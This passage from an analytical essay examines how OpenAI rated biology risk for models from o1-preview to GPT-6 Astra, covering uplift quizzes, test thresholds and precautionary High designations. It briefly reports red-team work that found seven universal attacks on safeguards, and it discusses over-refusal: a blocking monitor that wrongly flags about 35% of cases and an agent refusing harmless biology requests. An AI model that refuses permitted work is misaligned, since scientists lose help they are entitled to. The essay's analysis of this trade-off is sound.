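On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Between 33 and 48 people took each version. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was greater than that, which gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99.

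P-values this high are informative, although a non-significant result often proves little. If OpenAI had tested whether the effect was *smaller* than 0.6, the p-values would have been roughly 0.05 and 0.01. The quizzes are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they do not rule out a moderate one, since OpenAI's margins of error put the gain on the first topic anywhere from about −3 to 15 points. OpenAI also cited the study as evidence that attackers could not make much progress by asking for harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use.

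Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had run small uplift trials in which people wrote plans with and without AI, but still could not rule out the higher risk level. Even after a human trial, a company may therefore have to decide whether to take precautions.

### The ratings of 2026

OpenAI has continued to use the precautionary designation. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for life-science research and reports six tests of the model alone and no human trial. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended High treatment to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the strongest of the three, scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

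In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI is more open about how it reached its decision. It gives the "indicative thresholds" for its High tests, which it had not done for o1-preview, and reports that Astra exceeded three out of four. The table shows only three of the tests. Astra must have passed the fourth, TroubleshootingBench.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
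|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon set | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra passes the Gryphon test only if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI now discloses that the test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered 16. Counting those 16 as correct is a precaution, because it gives the highest score the model could have reached. The scoring is probably not the only reason Astra passes, since it got 38 of the 44 questions it fully answered right (86%). The 2025 framework called for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, which would have avoided most of this guesswork.

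If the set already had 60 questions in September 2024, o1-preview outscored GPT-4o by only one or two questions.

OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It mentions previous studies of this kind among its evidence, but bases the conclusion on the four question sets. Two of these sets may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

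| Model | Biology rating | Main evidence | Sets kept from o1's rating | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Question sets and expert opinion | Long-form, Gryphon, ProtocolQA (now open-ended) | None reported |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High | Question sets | The same three | None reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Trend across tests, and judgment | The same three | Written quizzes, to test safeguards |
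| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Treated as High | Six tests of the model alone | Gryphon, ProtocolQA (open-ended) | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Treated as High | Four question sets | Gryphon, ProtocolQA (open-ended) | Mentions earlier laboratory studies |

OpenAI thus moved from Medium to High using the same kind of evidence it had used for o1. That is defensible under a precautionary rule, because a question set that cannot prove a model is High may still show that High is a serious possibility.

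### What precaution gains and costs

The main advantage of this approach is speed. OpenAI published the reports on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra within about three months. Active Site's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, so a company that ran a trial of each model would either delay nearly every release or get the results after the model was in use.

Treating a model as High as a precaution also makes testing easier, because the question becomes whether users can get past the safeguards. Testing that takes only people and computers, while testing whether a beginner could make a pathogen takes a laboratory. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had the UK's AI Security Institute attack prototypes of its protections. The institute found seven "universal" attacks, each of which worked on many different dangerous requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. Such testing still cannot prove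 that no successful attack exists.

The agent's safeguards covered more than the High definition required, because OpenAI also designed them to stop experts from getting help with known threats. Giving experts such help is roughly what Medium meant in 2024, when the framework required no extra safeguards at that level.

Scientists bear much of the burden. OpenAI trained the agent to withhold detailed help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, even though such work can lead to vaccines and treatments. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the monitor used for blocking caught 84% of the cases it should have, but about 35% of those it flagged did not belong in the blocked categories. The error rate may be quite different in ordinary use. OpenAI accepted that the agent would probably refuse some harmless requests.

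GPT-Rosalind-5.5 partly addresses this problem. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses malicious ones. OpenAI also limits access to approved organisations with suitable oversight and security. This should help established institutions, but small laboratories may find the requirements hard to meet.

A precautionary label can also hide how little anyone knows about what a model can do. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, called the decision on ChatGPT agent a "significant step". But it described OpenAI as "classifying" the agent as having High capability, when the company had only decided to treat it that way. OpenAI has blurred the distinction too. It wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's test results "met our threshold for High capability", but also that the company was "treating" the model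 as High.

Removing the Low and Medium levels made this worse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that they had helped people think about how models differed, even if they had little effect on releases. With only High and Critical left, a model that OpenAI can't quite exclude from High gets the same label as one just short of Critical.

A precautionary designation can be temporary, as it was in cybersecurity. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By September, it had determined that Astra reached Critical. Its experts had tested the model on real, well-protected software, and the model broke into a browser within two days without their guidance. Biology has no equally quick test of the whole task. More than a year after the decision on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called its High treatment precautionary.

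### If OpenAI had applied the rule to o1

Whether this rule would have required High safeguards for o1-preview depends on how strictly OpenAI had applied it. If the safeguards were required unless the tests excluded High, o1-preview would have needed them, because none of its September question sets was both clearly easier than coaching a novice and clearly too hard for the model.

Under the thresholds OpenAI used for Astra, o1-preview would probably have stayed below High. It scored 69% on the Gryphon set, where the threshold was 80%, and about 23% on the open-ended ProtocolQA, where the threshold was 54%. TroubleshootingBench did not exist yet, but no model that OpenAI reported on in August 2025 reached the 80th-percentile expert score on it. The virology test has changed format, so o1's score cannot be compared with the new threshold.

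Even this looser version would have improved the decision. OpenAI published expert baselines for the Gryphon set and the open-ended ProtocolQA in January 2025, only four months after rating o1-preview. A rule that put the burden of proof on OpenAI would have given it a reason to collect those baselines before the release.

The strict version would have changed the safeguards more than the scientific finding. OpenAI could still have written that o1-preview was probably Medium, but it would have had to treat the model as High. To release it, the company would then have had to either rely on the refusal training, which the Safety Advisory Group had given no credit, or add stronger protections.

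OpenAI may not have had those protections ready. The system it used for ChatGPT agent, which checked every conversation for dangerous biology, drew on more than a year of work. Without such a system in September 2024, OpenAI might have had to delay o1-preview, restrict access, or block detailed biology help with a cruder filter. The filter would have left programmers and mathematicians largely unaffected, but biologists would have lost a useful tool.

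Judging by Active Site's results, that restriction would probably have been unnecessary, but those results appeared 17 months after o1-preview was released. By then OpenAI had released stronger models, and it still could not rule out a High rating for them.
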